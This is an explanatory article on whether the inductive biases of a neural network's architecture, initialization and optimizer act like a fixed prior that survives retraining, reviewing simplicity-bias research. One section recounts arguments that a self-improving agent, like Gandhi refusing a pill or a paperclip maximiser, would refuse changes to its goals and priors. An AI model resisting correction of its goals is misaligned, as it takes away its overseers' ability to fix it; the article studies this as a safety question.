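# Inductive biases of architecture and optimizer as a fixed prior under neural network retraining

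## What does retraining change in a neural network, and what does it leave in place?

The inductive bias of a machine-learning system is whatever, apart from its training data, makes it settle on one solution among the many that fit the data. Much of a neural network's inductive bias comes from its architecture and the optimizer that trains it, both of which developers choose in advance. Developers often retrain networks on newer or better data, which replaces most of what the networks have learned but usually leaves the architecture and optimizer unchanged. The architecture and optimizer therefore resemble a prior, which in Bayesian statistics is the set of probabilities assigned before seeing any evidence. Some writers on AI safety have argued that a self-improving agent would not repair a bad prior, because it would use that same prior to judge the repair. Whether a neural network's inductive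 bias is fixed in a similar way depends partly on how training works.

### Weights, architecture and optimizer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights, and training adjusts them. Large language models have billions of weights or more, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Training does not change the architecture, which includes the number of layers, the connections between them and the choice of non-linear functions. An architecture computes a particular function only once its weights are filled in, and different weights may produce a different function. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe learning as finding a good setting of the weights.

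Training starts from random weights, drawn according to an initialization rule, commonly from a bell curve of a chosen width. The basic optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), runs a small batch of training examples through the network and measures the errors with a loss function, a formula whose value falls as the outputs get closer to the right answers. It then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the better direction. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the step. A training run repeats this cycle a very large number of times. Adam and Muon, two optimizers common in work on language models, follow the same cycle but calculate the step differently. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the right answer at each point is the next token, which is a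 word or a piece of one.

The learner consists of the architecture, the initialization rule, the optimizer and their settings, which is everything in this process except the data. Two different learners can train on the same examples, fit all of them correctly, and still learn functions that give different outputs on new cases, because the learners have different inductive biases. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias, as quoted by Gordon and Desjardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than agreement with the examples. Saying that a learner "prefers" or "favours" some functions means only that training produces them more often than others.

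Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a bias can be a restriction or a preference. For example, a model restricted to straight boundaries between categories will never return a curved one, whatever the data. Modern networks are so flexible that such restrictions exclude very little, so preferences mostly determine which solution is chosen.

The introductory website AISafety.info gives an everyday example of a bias that data cannot fix. Someone logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines indefinitely. Energy goes up and down, so the forecast for next month is absurd. Another month of logging will improve the curve between the points, but the forecast beyond them will be just as absurd because the rule for extending the line has not changed.

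### Retraining from scratch and fine-tuning

The word "retraining" covers two procedures. In retraining from scratch, developers discard the old weights, draw new random ones and repeat the whole training process. *TFGN* (2026), a paper on training language models on several subjects in succession, defines its from-scratch condition as starting with random values for all parameters and no previously trained network. In fine-tuning, developers start with the weights from an earlier run and continue training on new data. Practitioners often reserve "fine-tuning" for short runs on specialized examples, and use "continued pretraining" when the new data are a large body of ordinary text. Both start from existing weights, so "fine-tuning" can cover both.

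The choice between retraining a model from scratch and training it further usually depends on cost. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, call retraining a language model from scratch "prohibitively expensive". They instead took six open-weight models, with one to eight billion weights, and trained them further on web pages collected after each model's original data ended. They kept the optimizer and tokenization scheme in line with the original training. Five of the six models improved on questions about later events. For one of them, OLMo2-7B, 25% of the true/false answers about those events went from wrong to right and 13% from right to wrong. The new data came to at most 40 billion tokens, less than 1% of the roughly 4.2 trillion in that model's original training. A little further training thus changed many of the model's answers without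 a change in architecture or optimizer.

The optimizer settings are less stable. Öncel and colleagues tried two to nine learning rates for each model and found that the best rate for acquiring new knowledge and the best rate for keeping general ability differed by roughly a factor of ten. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a recipe in which developers raise the learning rate again at the start of the new run and mix in a small amount of the old data. Developers can also change the optimizer between stages, which is the subject of *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026).

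| | Retraining from scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | New, or old and new together | New, usually far less than before |
| Starting weights | A fresh random draw | The weights from the earlier run |
| Architecture | Kept, unless developers redesign it | Kept, sometimes with small added parts |
| Initialization rule | Applied again | Not applied to the existing weights |
| Optimizer | Kept, unless developers replace it | Usually kept, but developers can switch |
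| Settings such as learning rate | Kept or retuned | Often retuned |

Fine-tuning starts from weights shaped by all the earlier data, whereas retraining from scratch discards those weights. A tendency that survives fine-tuning could therefore come from either the learner or the earlier data. If the tendency returns after retraining from scratch on quite different data, the learner is a much more likely cause. The comparison with a fixed prior is therefore clearest for retraining from scratch, which is also the most expensive procedure for developers of large models to repeat.

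When they do pay for it, they often change the learner too. DeepSeek advertises "key upgrades in architecture and optimization" in its V4 models, including a new design for attention (the part of the network that combines information from different positions in the text), new connections between layers, and the Muon optimizer. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), a reference page for developers, still lists the architecture type as a transformer, the general design that most large language models share. So DeepSeek replaced several parts of the learner but kept its general design. We can't tell from a list of components how much of the inductive bias was lost with the replaced parts.

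### Why a learner needs a bias

A learner with no inductive bias cannot generalize, as a simple count shows. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) works with functions that take seven yes/no inputs and return a single yes or no. Seven binary inputs make 2^7 = 128 possible cases, and each function gives an answer for every case, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If a learner trains on the right answers for 64 of the cases, the other 64 answers remain open, so 2^64 functions, about 1.8 × 10^19, fit the training data perfectly.

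For any one of the 64 unseen cases, exactly half of the remaining functions return yes and half return no, so a learner that picks among them at random, with no preference, will be right about that case half the time. On average it will get 32 of the unseen cases right. More than 95% of the functions score between 24 and 40, and only one scores 64. More data would not help much, because even after training on 127 of the 128 cases, two functions are left, and one returns yes for the last case while the other returns no.

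Mingard and colleagues compared this unbiased learner with actual networks. The unbiased learner did no better than chance. The networks did much better when the function to be learned was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. This is because their function prior, the probability that a network with random weights computes each function, is far from uniform.

The general result is known as the no-free-lunch theorem. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), David Wolpert proved a version in 1996 in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases over all possible yes/no problems. A learner that beats chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others.

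Almost all the problems in that average have no pattern, but Goldblum and colleagues show that real datasets compress well, which means they contain a lot of regularity. So a learner biased towards regular functions can do well on most problems people actually have.

Experience cannot supply the bias if none is there at the start. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed rule that turns any number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives if its rule returns that number unchanged. On the first three days the numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the first generation contained every possible rule equally often, then one in nineteen of the remaining creatures survives a new number on day four. This is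 the rate expected by chance, so three days of selection have not prepared the population for a fourth number. Selection would help if some rules had been more common than others in the first generation, for instance if simple rules had been more common than complicated ones.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove the same thing for learning across whole problems. A learner that starts with no bias has no basis for favoring any solution to the next problem, however many problems it has already solved. The proof is simple and shows only that some preference must come from outside the data at the start. It doesn't establish which preference that is, or whether it still makes a difference after trillions of tokens of text.

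### Faults that an agent would not repair

The idea of a component that self-improvement leaves unchanged comes from a separate literature on agents that can rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, asks which faults such an agent would correct without being told to. One fault it should correct is a mistaken belief about General Relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The mistake makes the agent's predictions worse, and the agent will find and fix it as its understanding of the world improves, whatever its goals are.

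Goals, by contrast, are what Yudkowsky calls a reflectively consistent degree of freedom. They can take several values, and an agent with any one of them would, other things being equal, choose only successors that share it. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he can foresee the killings, which are bad by his present values. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would refuse a change to its goals for the same reason. More intelligence would not bring the two closer together, since each, on reflection, wants to keep the goals it has.

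He thinks that decision theories, the rules by which agents turn beliefs and goals into choices, probably belong in the same class. One example is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. Another is "son of CDT", the rule that an agent using causal decision theory, which considers only what its acts cause, would write into its successors. These two rules differ, but both seem stable under reflection, so people can't rely on an agent to notice if it has the wrong one from a human point of view.

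Bayesian priors are the case that matters most for neural networks. Suppose an agent's prior gives 90% to one hypothesis and 10% to its rival, and someone offers it a replacement prior with the numbers reversed. To judge the offer, the agent has to estimate how well the replacement would predict, and it can only use its own probabilities to do so. It therefore concludes that the replacement has a 90% chance of favouring the wrong hypothesis. The philosopher David Lewis called an inductive method "immodest" if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as every rival. The agent is willing to build a successor that has updated the old prior on evidence, but it sees no reason to build one that starts from a different prior.

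An agent with a strange prior may still learn about gravity well, because evidence about gravity is everywhere, but the fault shows up where evidence is thin. Yudkowsky's example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets an agent to hand over its money by promising a reward so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify paying. He qualifies the argument, saying only that priors are consistent under reflection "by default" and that faults in them "might not automatically fix themselves". Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's page, accepted the concept but thought it more promising to build systems that defer to human judgment on such matters.

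### The argument for neural networks

Yudkowsky's agent has an explicit prior, which it can inspect and compare with others. A neural network trained in the ordinary way has no such table of probabilities. If anything does the job of the prior, it is the learner, and the argument that a flaw there would be just as permanent can be set out in five premises:

1. Generalizing from examples requires preferences that the data do not supply.
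2. In neural networks, these preferences come from the learner.
3. Retraining on new data leaves them in place.
4. They shape the traits that matter in an advanced system, such as its goals and its decision theory.
5. The trained system's own reflection would not correct them.

The conclusion is that the component which self-improvement cannot repair has moved, from an explicit prior to the learner.

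This argument is a reconstruction from several sources, and no single author has made it in full. The first three premises come from learning theory and the practice of deep learning, and the last comes from work on reflective agents. The following sections test the premises, some of which are much more secure than others.

The count of functions supports premise 1 about as strongly as a premise of this kind can be supported. Premise 2 fits a network trained from scratch, but a fine-tuned network also gets preferences from the data that shaped its starting weights. Premise 3 is true almost by definition when developers run the same learner again, but they often change the learner, as DeepSeek's V4 models illustrate. Even an unchanged preference may stop affecting the outcome once there is enough data to outweigh it. AISafety.info makes the modest version of the claim, that a superintelligence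 built by deep learning would probably "start off" with the biases common to neural networks.

Premise 4 requires the largest extrapolation. It concerns what a system wants, but some of the evidence for premises 1 and 2 comes from functions of seven yes/no inputs.

Premise 5 also has a problem. Gandhi decides whether to take the pill using the same values the pill threatens. A trained network does not use its optimizer to make decisions in this way. The optimizer helped produce the network, but the network may now be able to assess training methods, much as a human engineer does, and might conclude that its own was poor. Premise 3 does not solve this problem, because it establishes only that retraining happens to leave the learner unchanged. A fault that lasts for that reason would last only until a person or a capable system looked for it.

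## Which functions does an untrained network favour?

An untrained network with random weights already computes a function, and the common designs produce certain functions vastly more often than others. Researchers have found this by sampling untrained networks, and for some designs they have proved part of it. The preference comes from the architecture and the initialization rule. If all functions were equally likely before training, any inductive bias would have to come from the optimizer.

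### The parameter-function map

Take a network with p adjustable numbers. One complete setting of them is a list θ, and Θ is the set of all such lists. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, defined the parameter-function map as

M: Θ → F, θ ↦ f_θ

where F is the set of functions that the architecture can compute, and f_θ is the one it computes with the setting θ. The initialization rule supplies a probability distribution over Θ, and the function prior follows from it:

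P(f) = the probability that M(θ) = f, when θ comes from the initialization rule.

Suppose we draw a network's weights at random, run every possible input through the network, write down the outputs, and repeat this many times. P(f) is the share of draws that produce the function f.

Many settings of θ give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes θ but not the outputs. Symmetries of this kind apply to every function, but some functions arise from a wide range of settings, while others require many weights to be balanced so precisely that a random draw will almost never produce them.

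Each retraining from scratch draws a new θ, so the starting function varies, but P(f) stays the same because it depends only on the architecture and the initialization rule. P(f) is the part of the learner that most closely matches a prior in the statistical sense.

### Sampling a small network

Counting functions is practical only when the network is small. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and a single yes/no output, which makes 2,001 adjustable numbers. The units were ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. This architecture can compute almost all of the 2^128 functions of seven yes/no inputs. They drew random weights up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function came up. They drew the weights from normal and uniform distributions of several widths,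 and the choice made very little difference to the overall curve.

They then ranked the functions from most to least common. The frequencies fitted Zipf's law, a pattern familiar from word counts in which frequency is inversely proportional to rank:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128)

Since ln 2^128 is about 88.7, the formula gives the top-ranked function a probability of about 0.011, the tenth about 0.001 and the millionth about 10^-8. A uniform choice would give every function a probability of 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39, so the top function is roughly 4 × 10^36 times as likely as under a uniform choice. If the law holds at every rank, about 2 × 10^19 of the 3.4 × 10^38 functions account for half of all draws, and only about one function in 89 is more likely than under a uniform choice.

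Most of that curve is extrapolation. A sample of 10^10 draws can't measure probabilities much below 10^-10, so the experiment covered about eight of the 39 orders of magnitude in the formula. The reason to trust the rest is that the formula fitted the measured part without any adjustable parameters. The figure for the top-ranked function is also only approximate, because a later experiment on a similar network found that the formula fits better further down the ranking.

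The common functions were also simple, meaning that their outputs compress well. The researchers measured this by listing a function's outputs for all 128 inputs, taken in numerical order, and applying a version of Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files, to the resulting 128-bit string. Every function with a high probability had a low compressed size. They found a similar correlation in a four-layer image network, using a random sample of 1,000 small photographs, although there they had to estimate the probabilities and use a cruder measure of complexity. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper, cites this work as evidence that a function's probability falls exponentially with its complexity.

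### Why the likely functions are simple

The explanation comes from a result about random inputs to any fixed procedure. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived an upper bound on how often a map produces a given output x when its inputs are random. In the form that Valle Pérez and colleagues used for networks, where x is a function f, it reads

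P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

with K(f) an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The inequality is approximate.

The derivation assigns each output of the map a binary codeword, short for common outputs and long for rare ones. A standard method gives an output with probability P a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P bits, so one that comes up once in 1,024 draws gets about 11 bits. Anyone who has the map can run it on every possible input to rebuild the list of outputs and their probabilities, then use the codeword to pick out the right entry. Given the map, the codeword is therefore a full description of the output. This means that a common output always has a short description, and an output that needs at least 100 bits can't have a probability much above 2^-100, or about 10^-30.

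This bounds complexity *given the map*. If the map takes few bits to describe compared with a typical output, the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity is nearly the same and can be used instead. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so Dingle and colleagues estimated it with a compressor. They count the distinct patterns the compressor finds in the string, average the count over forward and backward readings, and multiply by log₂ of the string's length. For a 128-bit string the multiplier is 7, so a function whose outputs break into 12 patterns scores 84, while a constant function scores 7.

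The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the output. The slope a is roughly log₂ of the number of possible outputs divided by the largest complexity score among them, and is usually within a factor of ten of 1. The offset b raises or lowers the whole line. Its default value is 0, and a small sample is usually enough to improve on that. (Dingle and colleagues write it with a minus sign, which is only a convention.)

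The map has to meet five conditions:

- Its own description is much shorter than that of a typical output.
- It has many more inputs than outputs, so that probabilities have room to differ.
- It has a large number of outputs.
- It is non-linear.
- Most of its outputs are not pseudorandom, like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compressor can't shorten.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. The instructions for computing a network's outputs are to read in the weights, fill in the architecture and evaluate every input. These instructions hardly get longer with each added input bit, while the list of outputs doubles. They regard the last condition as the least understood, and their evidence for it is that they found no function with both a high probability and a high complexity score. The mathematics is also strictly valid only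 for very complex outputs, and nobody has fully explained its observed success on 128-bit strings.

Dingle and colleagues also tested a map that is not simple. They filled a 32 × 32 grid with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied it by a string of bits, and converted each result to 0 or 1 according to its sign, much as a single layer of a network with frozen weights would. The bias was strong, with fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounting for over half of the inputs. But the favoured outputs were no simpler than the others, because they reflected the grid's random entries. This suggests a limit on the argument for fine-tuning, which starts from the weights of an earlier training run. Those weights are a long list of specific numbers, so the procedure is not a simple map, and the bound gives no reason to expect it to favour simple outputs.

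The main limitation, which Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, is that these arguments "do not prove that maps are biased". They show only that any bias would be towards simplicity. A uniform prior would also satisfy the bound, because it would give every function a probability of 2^-128, which is about as low as the bound goes. In 2024, *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* still described it as unsettled which systems show the bias.

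The bound is also only an upper limit on probability, so a simple function can be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) found that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are that simple, so these outputs can't account for much of the total probability.

### Biases that have been proved

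A direct proof shows that the prior is uneven for some networks. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues studied the perceptron, a network with a single unit, in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019). The perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and returns 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The entropy of a function here measures how evenly its outputs divide between 0 and 1. If a fraction p of the inputs gives 1, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split.

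Their theorem concerns t, the number of inputs for which a random perceptron returns 1. With n inputs, t is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1, so each value has probability 2^-n. With two inputs there are four cases, which can be worked out by hand. The input 00 always gives 0, because its total is zero. The other three depend on the signs and sizes of the two weights:

| Weights drawn | Function computed | t | Probability |
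|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | Always 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Opposite signs, negative one larger | 1 only if the positively weighted input is 1 and the other is 0 (two functions) | 1 | 1/4 in total, 1/8 each |
| Opposite signs, positive one larger | Copies the positively weighted input (two functions) | 2 | 1/4 in total, 1/8 each |
| Both positive | 1 unless both inputs are 0 | 3 | 1/4 |

The general proof follows the same steps, fixing the sizes of the weights and varying only their signs. The 2^n sign patterns are equally likely, and Mingard and colleagues showed that each gives a different t. So t is uniform for any weight distribution that is symmetric between plus and minus.

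A uniform t makes the prior over functions very uneven, because few functions have an extreme t. With five inputs, the function that always returns 0 has a probability of 1/32. The perceptron can also compute 370 functions that return 1 for exactly half the input combinations, and their combined probability is 1/32 too. The constant function is therefore 370 times as likely as the average evenly split one. Among the 370, the function that copies the last input is about ten times as likely as the average when the weights come from a bell curve, and about three times as likely when they come from a uniform distribution.

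The theorem covers only perceptrons, which can't compute most functions. For deeper networks, Mingard and colleagues proved that adding a ReLU layer never raises the average entropy, provided the layers are infinitely wide and each unit's constant term is either absent or large enough. In their simulations of very deep networks, almost every draw gave a constant function. They found one exception, a single perceptron whose inputs are coded as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. It always splits the inputs about evenly, but the usual bias returns as layers are added.

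De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that wide ReLU networks with random weights have a different kind of bias, in that their outputs rarely change when a few input bits are flipped. For large n, the average distance from an n-bit input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently is at least √(n / (2π ln n)) bits. This bound is about 5 for a thousand bits, whereas the distance is 1 for a classifier chosen uniformly from all possible ones. The contrast is larger when the bits are flipped in random order. In simulations, it takes about n/3 flips to change a random network's output, which is over 300 for a thousand bits, whereas it takes two for the uniformly chosen classifier.

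This happens because each input bit contributes little to a sum over many. Before it is converted to yes or no, the network's output is a number with variance Q across networks. Flipping one input bit shifts this number by a random amount with a variance of at most about 4Q/n. If the shifts are roughly independent, their variances add, so it takes at least about n/4 flips before the total shift is comparable to the number itself and can change its sign. This argument is heuristic, and the theorems rely on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide layers. Simulations of networks with two hidden layers matched the predicted distance to the nearest differently classified input to within 1.5%.

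### Four meanings of "simple"

These results use "simple" in different senses. A *compressible* function has a short description. A *low-entropy* function gives nearly the same answer everywhere. An *insensitive* function rarely changes its answer when one input bit flips. Its average sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all inputs. A *low-frequency* function varies slowly, so slow waves dominate when it is written as a sum of waves. For yes/no functions, average sensitivity equals average frequency if each wave is weighted by the square of its strength, so "insensitive" and "low-frequency" largely mean the same thing for them.

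The other senses come apart, as a few functions of seven inputs show:

| Function | Description | Average sensitivity (0 to 7) | Entropy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Very short | 0 | 0 |
| Copy one input | Very short | 1 | 1 |
| Majority: are most inputs 1? | Short | 2.2 | 1 |
| Parity: is the number of 1s even? | Short | 7 | 1 |
| 1 for five inputs picked at random | About 28 bits | About 0.5 | 0.24 |
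| A typical function | About 128 bits | About 3.5 | Close to 1 |

A function can have a short description and still be unlikely in an untrained network, and parity is the clearest example. A one-line program computes it, but flipping any single input always changes the answer. De Palma and colleagues' result implies that the probability of a wide random ReLU network computing parity shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. Likely functions do tend to have short descriptions, because all functions as insensitive to input flips as those a random network typically computes have low Kolmogorov complexity.

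Entropy is the weakest of the four measures. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on target functions that all had the maximum entropy of 1, and the networks still made more errors on the less compressible ones. Across the functions they sampled, the measures were correlated but not interchangeable. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) lists several more definitions from the literature, such as the number of straight pieces in the boundary between categories. He finds no consensus among them, though he expects most to agree outside specially constructed functions. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) takes no position on which measure is right. The claim that neural networks prefer simple functions is therefore best supported when "simple" means that the output rarely changes with small changes to the input, and is less reliable when it means that a short program can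 compute the function.

### How the prior depends on the design

Most of the results so far concern ReLU networks, and other designs can behave very differently. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) built networks with random weights and two inputs, evaluated each on a grid of points, and treated the result as a greyscale picture. They scored the pictures by frequency, compressibility, and a polynomial-based measure, and the three scores were closely correlated.

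The complexity of the pictures depended heavily on the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies. Virtually all the ReLU networks produced smooth, low-complexity pictures, at any depth and any size of weights. Networks with GELU or Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU, behaved in much the same way. With tanh, Gaussian or sine functions, complexity rose steeply as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. Mingard and colleagues likewise noted that some settings of tanh networks appear to give a prior with no bias.

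Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, kept complexity low for every activation function. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised complexity. By these measures, a developer can change a network's width without changing its prior, but replacing ReLU with a sine function changes it greatly.

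Teney and colleagues also designed a network whose random weights give every frequency equal strength, to show that the bias is not inevitable. Its pictures looked like static. Gradient descent could still train it, but it was useless in practice because it had no bias towards any level of complexity.

Some components of a transformer bias it toward simple functions, and others toward complex ones. Teney and colleagues gave untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, one random token and had each generate 100 more. Averaged over 1,000 sequences, the output was fairly repetitive, as Goldblum and colleagues had found earlier. Replacing GPT-2's usual GELU activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex, and replacing it with ReLU made them less complex.

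Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a more exact result by considering the sensitivity of individual inputs instead of the average. For long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity inputs. Parity has none, so a random transformer almost surely doesn't compute it. The function that copies the first bit also has none, because flipping that bit always changes the answer, even though its average sensitivity is only 1. Majority has a very large number of inputs where no single flip changes the answer, and transformers learn it reliably.

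A random perceptron is more likely to copy an input than to compute any other evenly split function, but a random transformer almost never does so on long inputs. The comparison is limited because Kövér and colleagues require one network to handle inputs of every length with a fixed margin of confidence. Only constant functions can meet this requirement when the authors include the small number that normally keeps layer normalization from dividing by zero. The theorem doesn't rule out a real transformer copying the first symbol of a short text.

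Several studies have compared transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design that reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, cite earlier experiments in which transformers learned less sensitive functions than LSTMs did. In their own experiments, they trained both designs on data with some input bits flipped at random. When the target was the majority of five relevant bits among 20 or 40, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. On randomly chosen functions of a few bits, however, the transformers often learned a simpler function that fitted the noisy data nearly as well as possible but gave wrong answers on clean inputs.

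Paren found a similar trade-off between transformers and plain layered networks trained on parity tasks. The transformers performed better under noise, while the plain networks did better on complex patterns as the data grew. However, his transformers had about 35 times as many weights and were trained with different settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. Comparisons of trained networks also can't separate the function prior from the effects of the optimizer.

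Teney and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of architecture from that of training by changing the activation function while keeping the training method fixed. The task was to add several whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4 was small. With a smaller divisor, the answer alternates faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the task for 10, but for 7 and 4 they fitted the training examples perfectly and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers tuned a multiplier that shifts the prior towards complexity.

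Teney and colleagues also tested whether the starting weights alone could explain such differences. They took an architecture biased towards simplicity and started gradient descent from weights that made it compute a complex function, but training did not end at a complex solution. They concluded that the architecture shapes both the untrained network and the solutions that gradient descent finds, so a complex starting point is not enough to override the architecture's bias.

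## Does the untrained network's prior survive training?

The function prior describes untrained networks, so it matters for retraining only if its biases persist after training. Researchers usually test this by comparing real training with a hypothetical procedure that draws random weights until the resulting network fits the training data. This procedure uses no gradients, so the function prior alone determines how often it produces each function that fits. If real training produces the same functions about as often, the prior has survived. Some experiments have found close agreement, while others have found that the optimizer and its settings change the outcome a great deal.

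### Two probabilities for each function

Let S be a training set. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a random network computes the function f, given that the network fits S:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S)

If the training labels are exactly right, a function either fits all of them or does not, so P(S|f) is 1 or 0. P(S) is the probability that a random network fits S, which is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that do. The rule therefore reduces to

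P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it does not.

Suppose there are only three functions, with prior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the data rule out the first. P(S) is then 0.10, and the other two functions get posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The second function is still nine times as likely as the third, because the data can eliminate functions but can't change the odds between the ones that remain.

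The optimizer distribution, P_SGD(f|S), is the share of SGD training runs that end at f when each run starts from freshly drawn random weights. It need not equal P_B(f|S), which depends on how many weight settings compute f. Even if few settings compute a function, SGD could still reach it from many starting points.

### How closely trained networks match the prior

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated both quantities for several kinds of network. They posed every task as a choice between two classes: handwritten digits from MNIST as even or odd, photographs of clothing as one of two groups, film reviews as positive or not, and measurements of the ionosphere as one of two types. The networks were plain layered networks, convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) and LSTMs.

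No one can list a network's answers to every possible image, so the researchers identified each function by its answers on a small test set, usually of 100 examples. Even then, 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, functions fit the training data. For each setting, they trained between 10^4 and 10^6 networks, usually stopping each run at the first pass through the data with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

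Mingard and colleagues could not estimate P_B by guessing weights, because a random network has practically no chance of labelling 10,000 training images correctly. Instead they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes random networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide. In such networks, the outputs for any set of inputs jointly follow a many-dimensional bell curve, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two inputs are correlated. The distribution of outputs on the test images can then be calculated from the training labels using known formulas. They drew up to ten million samples from this distribution and converted each output to yes or no.

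For a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 digits, the distributions from SGD and the Gaussian process agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each. Their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function that fits the training data has a probability of only about 10^-30. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process, so SGD did slightly worse than random sampling would have.

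When Mingard and colleagues changed the architecture by adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal from each small patch of an image, the probability of the best function they found on the clothing task rose under both methods. The two distributions also matched well for Adam and three other relatives of SGD, and less closely for the LSTM on film reviews.

Adam and Adagrad produced nearly the same distribution, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Batch size, the number of examples in each step, also mattered. With Adam on the digits, the mean error was 1.13% at a batch size of 32 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at 512 reduced it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, which is fair on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but a developer would still care about an error rate that more than doubles.

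The agreement between trained networks and the Gaussian process also depends on clean data. With 20% of the training labels randomized, the trained networks had a mean error of 13.4%, against 5.80% for the Gaussian process. Functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process samples but only 24.3% of the training runs, so most runs ended at functions that never appeared in the Gaussian process samples.

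Their explanation, which they call heuristic, is that if one function takes up vastly more of the weight space than the others that fit the data, almost any search will find it first. When some labels are random, no simple function fits, the functions that do fit take up more similar amounts of space, and the details of the search determine which one it finds.

The method limits what the match can establish. All the tasks had two answers. Doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed, so the test sets stayed small. Two functions that agree on 100 ordinary images therefore count as the same function even if they differ on unusual ones, where evidence is thin and a bad prior is expected to do harm. The functions with high error were too rare to measure under SGD, so their probabilities are a conjecture. For the usual classification loss, estimating P_B required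 a further approximation.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the Gaussian process requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues partly answer this in their 2025 paper on the inbuilt Occam's razor. They found that the infinite-width calculation closely matched SGD on networks only 40 units wide, though the task was to learn a function of just seven yes/no inputs.

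### What happens when the prior is weaker

P_B and P_SGD might be correlated without one causing the other, because some other property of the networks might produce good generalization in both random and trained networks. To test this, researchers need to change the prior and see whether the trained networks change with it. This is difficult with ReLU networks because their prior hardly depends on the size of the weights.

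Mingard and colleagues used tanh networks instead. The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1. The units respond gradually when the initialization scale σ_w is small, but when it is large, most of them output values near −1 or 1, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the network becomes what physicists call chaotic. Raising σ_w therefore weakens the bias towards simple functions without changing the architecture.

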